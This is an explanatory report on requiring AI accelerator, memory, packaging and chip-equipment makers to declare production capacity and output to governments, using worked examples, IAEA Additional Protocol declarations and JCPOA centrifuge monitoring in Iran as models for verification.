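# Reporting of production capacity and output by AI chip and chip-equipment makers to governments

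## What chip and equipment makers produce, and what a declaration would count

AI accelerators are chips, or packages of chips, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A few companies design them, and one company in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography, etching and deposition equipment to print and build up circuits on silicon. Governments may want to know how many accelerators this industry can produce because they fear a shortage at home, want to keep the chips from a rival, or are considering an international agreement to limit AI development through the hardware it needs.

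One way for governments to learn what chip and equipment makers produce is to require them to report it. A declaration here means a formal statement of activities or quantities that a company or state must give to an authority, and verification means checking that statement against inspections, records or independent evidence. States must already make declarations about nuclear equipment and chemical plants, and some governments can compel companies to answer questions about their production. Applying the practice to AI hardware first requires deciding what to count, because an accelerator passes through several kinds of company before anyone can use it, and each counts something different.

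### From a design to a server

The process starts with a design. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of figures from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes over 60 percent of the total computing power of AI chips to the American company Nvidia and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner and lists Marvell and Alchip among the firms that support Amazon's own design unit. Broadcom places orders with the manufacturer on Google's behalf, so a reporting rule addressed to "the designer" would have to settle which of the two companies declares the chip.

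Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD own no fabs, the factories that make chips. They hire a foundry, a company whose fabs make chips that others have designed. The fab builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon, over several months. The finished wafer carries dozens of identical large chips. The market researcher TrendForce put Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's (TSMC's) share of foundry sales at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every sort. For the most advanced processes, TSMC has almost 90 percent of capacity, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the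 Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Three companies make HBM in quantity: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Their market shares are less certain than TSMC's. According to IFP, SK hynix and Micron together hold close to 80 percent of the market and Samsung about 20. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) reports that the market tracker Counterpoint Research projected 2026 shares for HBM4, the newest generation, of 54 percent for SK hynix, 28 for Samsung and 18 for Micron. By November, a research director at Counterpoint expected Samsung to take the largest share in 2027, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

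All three companies also make ordinary computer memory (DRAM) from the same kind of wafer. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) lists a fourth firm in that wider market, China's CXMT, with 9 percent of revenue. Analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) expect CXMT to also invest in HBM capacity, so a reporting duty that named only the three current makers could soon be incomplete.

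Advanced packaging joins the processor chips and the memory into one accelerator. Most leading AI chips use TSMC's version, which is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two large processor chips with eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導* reports that the research arm of the trade publication DIGITIMES forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. The remainder is growing, as the packaging firms ASE and Amkor are adding similar lines and Amazon plans to put some of its Trainium 3 chips through a rival Intel process in the first half of 2027. A declaration that counted only "CoWoS wafers" would omit the chips packaged by these other firms.

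Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then mount the accelerators in servers, alongside ordinary processors, ordinary memory, networking and cooling. The mix of parts also changes at this stage. According to Counterpoint, as reported by ITHome, data centres used to install four accelerators for each ordinary processor and now install about two. A count of servers or racks can therefore be converted into a count of accelerators only if the declaration specifies the server or rack model.

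All of these factories depend on equipment makers. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are among the largest makers of etching and deposition tools. Some of the tightest bottlenecks are in less familiar equipment. IFP notes that the Korean firm Hanmi has a near-monopoly on the machines that bond memory chips into stacks for SK hynix, and that these machines may limit SK hynix's HBM output at least as much as its supply of memory wafers does. The equipment these companies ship in one year becomes production capacity at foundries, memory makers and packaging plants in the next.

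### Capacity, utilisation, yield and output

Fabs usually state their size in wafer starts per month, which is the number of blank wafers that enter production each month. Production capacity is the most a plant can make in a stated period under stated conditions, and utilisation is the share of that capacity the plant uses. Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. Finished output, the figure a government most likely cares about, is the number of complete, working accelerators that leave the last factory.

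An invented example shows how the terms fit together. A fab has capacity for 10,000 wafers a month and uses 80 percent of it, so 8,000 wafers enter production. Each wafer has room for 60 candidate chips, which makes 480,000 candidates. At a yield of 70 percent, 336,000 of them work. If each accelerator needs two processor chips, the fab supports 168,000 accelerators a month. (This assumes a steady state, in which as many wafers finish each month as start.) As a formula:

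accelerators = capacity × utilisation × candidate chips per wafer × yield ÷ chips per accelerator

Suppose the fab truthfully declares its capacity and utilisation but nothing else. Its monthly output would be 144,000 accelerators at a yield of 60 percent and 192,000 at 80 percent, so each ten percentage points of yield adds 24,000. Higher yield can also offset lower utilisation. A fab running at only 70 percent of capacity with a yield of 80 percent would produce 168,000 accelerators, the same as this fab would at a yield of 70 percent.

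The gap is larger when the fab has other customers. Apple's phone and computer chips are made on the same TSMC lines as Nvidia's accelerators, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who name these two companies as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic (processor) production. If the invented fab gave 12 percent of its wafers to accelerators, its accelerator output would be 20,160 a month.

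| Utilisation | Wafers used for accelerators | Yield | Accelerators per month (invented fab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 60% | 144,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 70% | 168,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 192,000 |
| 70% | 100% | 80% | 168,000 |
| 80% | 12% | 70% | 20,160 |

So the product mix can matter far more than yield, and it changes from year to year. IFP cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that AI will take roughly 60 percent of TSMC's output on its 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's 12 percent also covers the 5-nanometre generation, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. A declaration of wafer starts with no breakdown by product would have been a very poor guide to accelerator output in 2025 but might be a tolerable one by 2027.

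Even complete data on the fab would not show how many accelerators can be finished. Each one needs processor chips, memory stacks and a packaging slot, and the scarcest of these limits output. If the invented accelerator takes eight HBM stacks, as Blackwell does, 168,000 of them require 1,344,000 stacks a month. If the memory makers deliver only a million, the packaging plant can finish 125,000 accelerators, and the processors for the other 43,000 go into storage. Packaging itself appears to lose few units, at least at TSMC. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a yield above 98 percent there, which would reduce the 168,000 to about 164,600. Testing might be the next constraint. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its successor Rubin perhaps seven times as long.

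A single number can misrepresent a chipmaker's capacity, because the same tools can often make different products. According to TSMC, its advanced processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and the company regularly moves capacity from the 5-nanometre family to the 3-nanometre one. A fab could accurately declare 10,000 wafers a month on each of two processes and be unable to run both at once. Memory makers can likewise shift wafers between ordinary memory and HBM as prices move. Samsung makes roughly 650,000 to 700,000 memory wafers a month, according to Herald Business, and IFP reports a target of about 250,000 a month for HBM by the end of 2026. A declaration form would therefore have to include the conditions stated in the definition of capacity (which product, which process, how much downtime, on what date).

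### What an equipment maker could declare

An equipment maker could report how many tools it has built, how many it has shipped, how many ordered tools it has yet to deliver, and how much each tool can process.

The difference between the number of tools built and the number shipped is stock that could go to any buyer at short notice. Shipment figures are much more useful when they include each tool's serial number, destination and installation date, because an authority can then look for that machine in that fab. Advanced tools are easier to count than chips because they are large and few.

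Throughput per tool turns a count of machines into an estimate of fab capacity. In another invented example, a lithography tool that processes 150 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day makes 90,000 passes in a 30-day month. A wafer goes through such a tool once for each layer that needs it. If the chip's design calls for 20 passes, the tool supports 4,500 wafer starts a month, and the 10,000-wafer fab needs at least three of them. If a new design calls for 25 passes, the same tool supports 3,600. The equipment maker knows how many passes the tool can make, and the chipmaker knows how many each wafer needs, so neither can declare the resulting capacity alone.

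The order backlog gives the earliest indication of future output. Tom's Hardware reports that equipment lead times have grown from three to six months to as long as eight, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, gives at least seven to nine months for packaging tools. The tools must then be installed, and wafers spend months in the fab, so an order placed today may well be a year or more away from producing its first accelerator. This gives useful warning to any authority that wants to act before the chips exist. But backlogs can change quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC raised its forecast of the tools it would need within six months of making it, and Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, put the July figure at 1.9 times the first. An annual declaration filed in January would have been badly out of date by the summer.

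Equipment figures are also incomplete, because output can rise without a new factory. Micron's chief executive told investors in June 2026 that the company was speeding up equipment replacement and upgrades to get the most out of its existing fabs (Kim, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파*). A count of new machines would miss an upgrade kit or a software change that lets an installed tool run faster. And because phone chips and AI chips are made with largely the same tools, shipment records show where capacity is going but not what the buyer will make. Bonding machines for HBM are a partial exception because they have fewer other uses.

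### Three purposes, and the data each needs

When governments ask for production data, they usually want to secure supply, enforce export controls or verify an agreement. A form written for one of these purposes will work poorly for the others.

Supply is the oldest concern. Chip shortages during the pandemic hit many industries, and in 2022 the US Congress responded with more than $50 billion for domestic research and manufacturing, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024). An official who fears a shortage needs to know how tight supply is at each stage of production and how long it will stay tight. Utilisation, lead times, unfilled orders and planned expansion help show this, as does Micron's statement in December 2025 that it could meet only 50 to 66 percent of customer demand. Totals for each class of product are enough, and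 an error of five or ten percent is tolerable. But because a missing two-dollar chip can stop a car factory, the survey has to reach well beyond AI.

Export controls apply to individual transactions. According to GAO, the US rules of October 2022 set technical thresholds above which a chip or tool needs a licence, and added controls on end use and on particular buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and industrial surveys, enforces these rules. To apply them, it needs to know each item's model, performance, buyer, destination and use. Total production mattered little until January 2026, when BIS began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's older H200 accelerator to China on condition that the sales not take chips or foundry capacity away from American customers. IFP points out that an exporter cannot fully establish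 that it meets this condition, because it does not know what TSMC or the memory makers would otherwise do with the capacity. BIS would have to ask the manufacturers for some of this information.

An agreement to limit AI hardware would require the most reporting. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of verification proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a regime that follows every new AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. They consider this technically feasible today because so few firms make advanced chips, HBM and EUV machines, though they set aside legal and commercial obstacles. Such a regime would need a complete account of wafers started, failed chips and what became of them, parts in storage, transfers between companies, and serial numbers of finished accelerators. It would also need equipment records to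 rule out undeclared fabs.

A one percent error, which a statistical survey of supply would treat as noise, would matter under an agreement. If one percent of the invented fab's output went missing, that would be 1,680 accelerators a month, or about 10,000 after six months. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a data centre once it reaches around 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, an accelerator commonly used as a yardstick. If the missing chips were of that class, six months of losses could fill a data centre near the limit of satellite detection. An agreement therefore probably could not rest on yield estimates, and inspectors would want to count the rejects as well, or to compare each company's declaration with those of its suppliers or customers.

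### What listed companies publish and what they keep to themselves

Most companies in the supply chain are publicly traded and report revenue, investment plans and commentary on demand to investors every quarter. TSMC, for example, reported foundry sales of about $40.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and in late 2025 its chief executive put demand for 3-nanometre wafers at three times capacity. Micron reported that it had shipped more than $1 billion of HBM4 by June 2026. Nvidia has gone further than most by giving investors total shipments for whole generations of its accelerators.

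Revenue is a poor measure of physical output, as the 2026 memory market shows. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while unit shipments rose only about 4 percent from the previous quarter, according to Counterpoint figures reported by ITHome. Counterpoint attributed the revenue growth mainly to prices. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the same period but fell as a share of the total because ordinary memory prices rose even faster. An analyst using revenue share to estimate production would have mistaken that decline for a shift away from HBM.

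Companies have commercial reasons to keep most of the figures in the formula above private. They do not routinely publish sales by chip model, wafer yields, packaging capacity, or how much of a plant each customer has reserved, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, draws its estimates from financial reports, analysts' notes and press coverage. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips, which Amazon builds largely for its own data centres, leaving no chip revenue from which to estimate volumes. For the invented fab, a factor of two would mean a range of about 120,000 to 240,000 accelerators a month.

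Estimates of packaging capacity, perhaps the most informative single number for AI chips in 2025, vary by source. Industry estimates in the Tom's Hardware report give TSMC over 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026. Analysts in UDN's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求* say 130,000 by the end of that year. UBS, in UDN's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張* (2026), estimates 160,000 worldwide, including 20,000 at ASE. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since one estimate covers the year and the others its last month, and UBS includes other companies. For 2027, figures for TSMC alone range from UBS's estimate of 180,000 to a reported target of 227,000. TSMC knows its own capacity, so a mandatory declaration could settle the figure with little effort if the form specified the date and which packaging steps to count.

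## Nuclear equipment makers under the IAEA Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that widens what a state must declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and where the agency's inspectors may go. Under it, a state describes the scale of every workshop that makes certain nuclear components, even if the workshop never handles uranium. This is the closest existing model for a reporting duty on chip-equipment makers, whose machines also matter mainly for what their buyers can produce with them.

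The IAEA's older inspections, known as safeguards, check that the uranium and plutonium a state declares stay in peaceful use. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accept these inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. However, a state can account for all the material it declares and still build a second plant in secret. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the reform of safeguards largely to the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting nuclear trade in February 1993 and approved the model text of the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997.

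### Fifteen activities

Article 2.a.(iv) of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires a "description of the scale of operations" at each location that carries out any of the 15 activities listed in Annex I. The first is making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to partly separate the heavier and lighter atoms. The rotor tube is the thin-walled spinning cylinder, typically 75 to 400 millimetres across, with a surface speed of around 300 metres per second or more. It must be made from strong, light material to very close tolerances.

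Other entries cover equipment for rival enrichment methods, reactor parts such as zirconium tubes and control rods, and machines that chop up used fuel. Two more cover heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, materials that some reactors use to slow neutrons. The definitions are technical. Graphite, for example, is covered if its impurities are below 5 parts per million of boron equivalent and its density is above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre. A manufacturer can therefore tell whether its product is covered by measuring it, without anyone having to judge what it is for.

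Mayhew recounts how Richard Hooper, then a director at the IAEA, explained the choice of entries to negotiators in 1997. Hooper said his colleagues had tried to list every known process for obtaining nuclear material and the signs that each process exists. Some signs are necessary and sufficient, while others are only suggestive. He put beryllium metal in the weaker group because a state could achieve the same effects without it, and beryllium is not on the list. The same distinction would apply to chip-making equipment. An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is strong evidence of advanced chipmaking, whereas many etching tools could belong to almost any fab.

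### What a state writes down

The protocol does not define "scale of operations". The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) give a working definition but, unlike the protocol, are not binding. Nearly all states that filed declarations before 2004 followed the earlier version of the guidelines.

A state makes a separate entry for each activity at each location, giving the organisation's name, an address precise enough for an inspector to find the site, and a description of the products detailed enough for the IAEA to relate them to the country's nuclear programme. To show the scale of the activity, the IAEA suggests reporting either the approximate production capacity and how much of it was used, or only production during the period. The second option leaves out unused capacity. If a workshop could make 200 rotor tubes a year but made 20, the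 state would report only the 20, and the IAEA would not learn from the entry that output could rise tenfold.

The guidelines also do not require a state to declare that a factory could make an Annex I item if the factory is not making any. When production stops, the state files one last entry and can then leave the location out until production resumes. An equivalent rule for AI hardware would omit a finished fab that has not started production and a memory line that could switch to HBM but has not. Those plants are among the most important to know about for a government worried about a sudden increase in output.

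The IAEA filled in forms for an imaginary country, Ruritania, to show states what an entry looks like. The last column below is calculated from the IAEA's figures.

| Invented company and product | Declared capacity per year | Declared use | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Machines Inc., rotor tubes and centrifuges | about 200 | 20 made "during the period" | unclear |
| Deuterium Ltd., heavy water, first declaration | about 200 tonnes | about 50% in service | 100 tonnes |
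| Deuterium Ltd., heavy water, first update | about 300 tonnes | about 70% in service | 210 tonnes |
| Specialty Metals Co., nuclear-grade graphite | about 1,000 tonnes | about 60% | 600 tonnes |

The heavy water entries show why capacity figures are useful. The implied production rate more than doubled between the two declarations. Production figures alone would have shown that increase, but not that the company had added 100 tonnes of capacity and still had 90 tonnes of it idle.

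The rotor tube entry does not show how much of its capacity the workshop used, because the form's header gives only a single date, 1 October 2001, and not the period in which the tubes were made. Twenty tubes in a year would be 10 percent of capacity, and twenty in three months would be 40 percent.

Graphite reporting is the best precedent for a foundry. Ruritania declares the company's total production of this grade and states that all but about ten tonnes went to non-nuclear uses. A chipmaker that makes both phone and AI chips on the same lines could likewise declare its total wafer starts and how many were for accelerators. The accelerator figure would need checking, because a company could hide accelerators by reporting them as other products.

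A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. After that, the state must send an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year, or confirm that nothing has changed. If a workshop doubled its output in January 2025, the IAEA might not learn of it until May 2026. This delay matters more in industries that grow faster.

The 2004 guidelines appear to be the current edition. The catalogue of the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation* publications still listed them in July 2025, beside broader guides published in 2012 and 2016, and the IAEA's page for the document showed no revision in August.

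### From a discrepancy to an inspection

The IAEA uses these entries to check whether a country's factories fit its declared nuclear programme, partly by comparing them with export reports. Under Article 2.a.(ix), a state reports each export of equipment or material on a second, much longer list, Annex II, giving the item, the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. These reports are quarterly and due within 60 days of the quarter's end. The importing state has to confirm the exporter's details only if the IAEA asks, and must then do so within 60 days. Annex I uses Annex II's definition of a rotor tube, so the manufacturing and export figures for rotor tubes cover the same item.

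Suppose a state declares that it made 1,000 rotor tubes in a year and exported 300, and its only declared enrichment plant installed 500. The other 200 could be spares, rejects or stock, or they could be in use at a plant that the IAEA does not know about. Article 2.a.(iv) does not specifically require a state to report rejects or stock, so the IAEA cannot tell from the declarations alone where the tubes are and has to ask the state.

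The state must clarify its declaration if the IAEA asks. If an inconsistency remains, the IAEA must give the state a chance to explain before seeking access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

Inspectors' access to a workshop then depends on its location. If it is on the site of a nuclear facility, they may visit it to check for undeclared activity, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two if they are visiting the site for another inspection. If it is elsewhere, they may visit it to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. A state that cannot provide access to an off-site workshop must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Inspectors therefore have less access to an off-site rotor workshop than to one on the site of an enrichment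 plant, although both could supply a secret plant equally well.

At an off-site workshop, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. The records are probably the most useful, because radiation detectors cannot detect a new rotor tube that has never held uranium. Inspectors at a chip factory would depend on records even more.

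Article 4 also bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" seeking to verify what states declare, which rules out a routine yearly audit of every workshop. The protocol's list of inspection activities does not mention continuous surveillance of a centrifuge workshop; Iran accepted such surveillance under a separate arrangement.

The IAEA also collects independent evidence alongside the annual declarations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). These totals give only a rough idea of how much evidence the agency gathers. They cover all its safeguards work and do not show how often anyone visited a component maker.

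### Commercial secrets

Centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and would also help a country trying to build a bomb. Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, in which the state and the IAEA agree on how to protect safety, physical security and sensitive information, including proprietary and commercial information, during an inspection. These arrangements may not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve the question that prompted the inspection.

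A state can tell the IAEA in its declaration that it will want managed access, as Ruritania does for parts of its centrifuge workshop. The government then proposes the details, and the IAEA assesses them against the purpose of the visit. Agreeing on the details in advance is optional, but it seems sensible for any plant where a dispute over access could delay an inspection.

Article 15 also requires the IAEA to keep the information it receives confidential. The agency's rules must cover the handling of secrets, the employment conditions of staff and the procedure after a suspected breach, and the Board must approve and periodically review them. The article does not provide compensation for a company whose secrets leak. A foundry that considers its yields among its most valuable secrets would probably want stronger protection before giving them to an international body.

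### Uranium mines declare more

The protocol's negotiators were more precise in the neighbouring provision, Article 2.a.(v). A state declares the location, operating status and estimated annual production capacity of each uranium mine and each plant that concentrates uranium or thorium ore. It also declares actual production for the whole country and, if the IAEA asks, for a single mine or plant.

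| | Component makers, Article 2.a.(iv) | Mines and concentration plants, Article 2.a.(v) | Exports, Article 2.a.(ix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Scale of operations" | Capacity of each; national production | Quantity in each shipment |
| Idle plants | Left out | Included | Not applicable |
| Timing | Yearly | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Access away from nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Selective visits, with no prior question needed | To resolve a question or inconsistency at the importer's location |

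The IAEA says the difference exists because it wants a complete picture of each country's nuclear material, including the ability to produce more. The extra data allow it to calculate how much of a country's capacity is in use. In Ruritania's entries, the operating uranium concentration plants have a combined capacity of 391 tonnes a year and national production is 250 tonnes, so the IAEA could calculate utilisation of about 64 percent without seeing any single mine's output.

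Even under the Additional Protocol, the "capacity" of a closed facility is ambiguous. Ruritania lists a temporarily closed uranium mine at 40 tonnes a year. In its next update, it lists its thorium plant at zero and reports that the plant will be shut for at least two years for maintenance and construction. Both choices are defensible, but a form for fabs would need one rule for a line closed for an upgrade.

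### How the duty reaches an American company

A treaty binds governments, so each state needs domestic rules that require companies to report the figures. In the United States, companies under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction follow Parts 781 to 799 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and those under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's follow Parts 75 and 110 of Title 10. Both groups file with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which compiles the reports into the national declaration.

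A manufacturer's location determines which form it fills in. Companies on the sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA has picked from an American list use Form AP-F, which is set out in a 2008 draft of the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*. A company elsewhere that makes, say, zirconium tubes uses the nearly identical Form AP-5, which BIS and the NRC explain in the *Report Handbook for Locations*. On either form, the company chooses one of 15 activity codes, identifies the building and enters its approximate annual production in items or kilograms. A responsible official certifies that the report is true and complete to the best of his or her knowledge.

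Neither form has a box for capacity. The United States has in effect chosen the less revealing of the IAEA's two options for component makers, though its forms for mines and concentration plants also cover capacity. American manufacturers also round their figures. They report quantities below ten exactly, but report 148 as 150 and 15,782 as 16,000. AP-F requires two significant figures for quantities of 1,000 or more.

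That precision may be adequate for judging whether a component industry fits a country's reactors, but it is too low for an agreement limiting AI chips. The hypothetical fab described earlier supports 168,000 accelerators a month, or 2,016,000 a year, which its owner would report as 2,000,000. The owner would report the same figure for any total from 1.95 million to just under 2.05 million. Rounding could therefore hide up to about 50,000 accelerators, enough for five of the 10,000-chip data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten place near the limit of satellite detection.

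The reporting work is modest. Companies file annual reports by 31 January, which gives BIS three and a half months before the IAEA's deadline, and report exports within 15 days of each quarter's end. In the handbook for locations, BIS and the NRC estimate about 129 respondents, 844 hours of work and a total cost of $43,205 a year, or around six and a half hours and $335 per respondent. The cost is low partly because the forms are short. A detailed account of wafers, rejects and serial numbers would cost far more.

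### Weaker terms for the nuclear powers

The IAEA's Board of Governors decided in 1997 that protocols to comprehensive safeguards agreements, which apply to states without nuclear weapons, must contain every measure in the Model Additional Protocol. It let the five recognised nuclear powers choose which measures to accept. Their protocols and India's differ significantly from the model, according to NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security.

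The British version, in force since 31 December 2020, is much narrower. The *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2024), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, requires a description of the scale of manufacturing only for activities linked to fuel-cycle operations in a state without nuclear weapons. A British company that made rotor tubes solely for British plants with no such links would apparently have nothing to declare. The same condition limits the reporting of mines and exports, and the mining provision omits capacity. The managed access article is also weaker, because it preserves the IAEA's ability to resolve a question or inconsistency but omits the broader guarantee about undeclared material and activities.

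This makes sense in the nuclear case because Britain is allowed to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is interested in British factories mostly for what it can learn about other countries. The same reasoning would not apply to a treaty limiting AI hardware. The production of the strongest AI powers would presumably matter most, and if they were allowed to declare only what they made for others, much of the hardware the treaty was meant to limit would go unreported.

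Joining is also voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2025, 138 had an Additional Protocol in force, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian account of the IAEA's annual safeguards statement. That leaves 44 without one. Signing a protocol does not always bring it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list from the end of 2024, shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but gives no date of entry into force.

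Even with the protocol in force, the IAEA can take a long time to determine whether a country has anything hidden. For 75 of the 138 states, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The IAEA bases the broader conclusion on much more than component makers' reports, so neither number measures how well Article 2.a.(iv) works by itself.

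### Lists that nobody has updated

When Mayhew examined Annexes I and II in 2022, they had not changed since 1997. He notes that Annex I omits technologies such as accelerator-driven systems, which use a particle accelerator to supply neutrons, and breeding blankets, which can surround a fusion reactor and produce its fuel. He also questions parts of Annex II, including its exclusion of very low-power reactors and its outdated standard for coolant pumps. A company working in one of these gaps could comply fully with the protocol and still give the IAEA incomplete information.

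According to Mayhew, negotiators took the Annex II list from the IAEA's voluntary trade-reporting scheme, largely to avoid negotiating a new list. The scheme's list came from the export-control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Many entries cover only items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, so a vessel built to hold a reactor core counts but an ordinary metal vessel does not. Few chip-making tools are specific enough to AI for such wording to work, though HBM bonding machines come closer. Mayhew adds that the negotiators deliberately left the Board free to add items with other uses.

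Article 16.b allows the Board to amend either list on the advice of a working group of experts open to all member states. The change takes effect four months later, without requiring each country to ratify it. By 2022 the Board had never used the procedure or convened such a group. The nearest attempt came in a broader committee on strengthening safeguards, set up in 2005 with a two-year mandate. The committee met six times and considered a proposal to look at updating the annexes, but its members could not agree on recommendations on any subject. Mayhew notes that many saw it as more a political process than a technical one.

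## Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture in Iran

Under the Additional Protocol, a state describes its centrifuge workshops once a year. Iran accepted much closer monitoring in 2015, when it agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. For about five years from January 2016, the IAEA counted the most important centrifuge parts Iran made and continuously monitored the machines that made them. The IAEA has been unable to verify production since February 2021 and does not expect to recover the information it missed.

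### Parts, machines and quotas

*Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the deal's nuclear commitments. (The Additional Protocol has a separate Annex I.) Its terms on centrifuge manufacture concentrate on rotor tubes and on bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Iran had to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those already inside centrifuges, and then report changes. The IAEA could count and number the items, and use cameras and seals to check that none were added or removed without being recorded.

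Iran also had to declare every location where it made these parts and the equipment it used, including flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels. A mandrel is a shaped core. Flow-forming machines press metal over it to make a thin seamless tube, while filament-winding machines wrap carbon fibre around it. The routine annual declaration does not require a list of such equipment.

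| Subject | Iran's obligation | The IAEA's check | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Initial inventory, then reports of changes | Counting, numbering, cameras and seals | 20 years |
| Machines and mandrels that make them | Declare all equipment and locations | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Centrifuges in storage | Use them only to replace failed ones | Continuous monitoring | 15 years |
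| Centrifuges at the main Natanz enrichment plant | Keep no more than 5,060, all of the basic IR-1 model | Access to the plant, daily on request | 10 years for the limit, 15 for the access |

Monitoring of centrifuge parts would have lasted until January 2036, ten years longer than the limit on centrifuges at Natanz. It would have given other governments some warning of a build-up even after Iran was free to install more centrifuges.

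The deal also limited production directly. Iran had to replace failed IR-1 centrifuges from storage and could make new ones only if the stock fell to 500. Even then, its monthly production could not exceed the average number that failed each month. From the end of the eighth year, it could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two newer models, at first without rotors.

To check such a quota, the IAEA needed to know the starting stock, the number of new machines and the number of failures. It confirmed that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it, and it monitored the store that supplied the replacement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran withdrew 97 IR-1s from storage for the main Natanz plant in the roughly three months before the arrangement broke down. An agreement that capped the production of AI accelerators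 would need the same kind of running count of stock, new chips and failures.

IAEA inspectors used cameras to record what working machines made and seals to confirm that idle machines had stayed idle. When Iran moved production out of its workshop at Karaj in January 2022, inspectors sealed every production machine there before removing the cameras (IAEA, 2022). At a new workshop at Natanz that April, they installed cameras before removing the seals (IAEA, 2022). No machine could therefore run unobserved during either change, although by then Iran was no longer letting the agency see the recordings.

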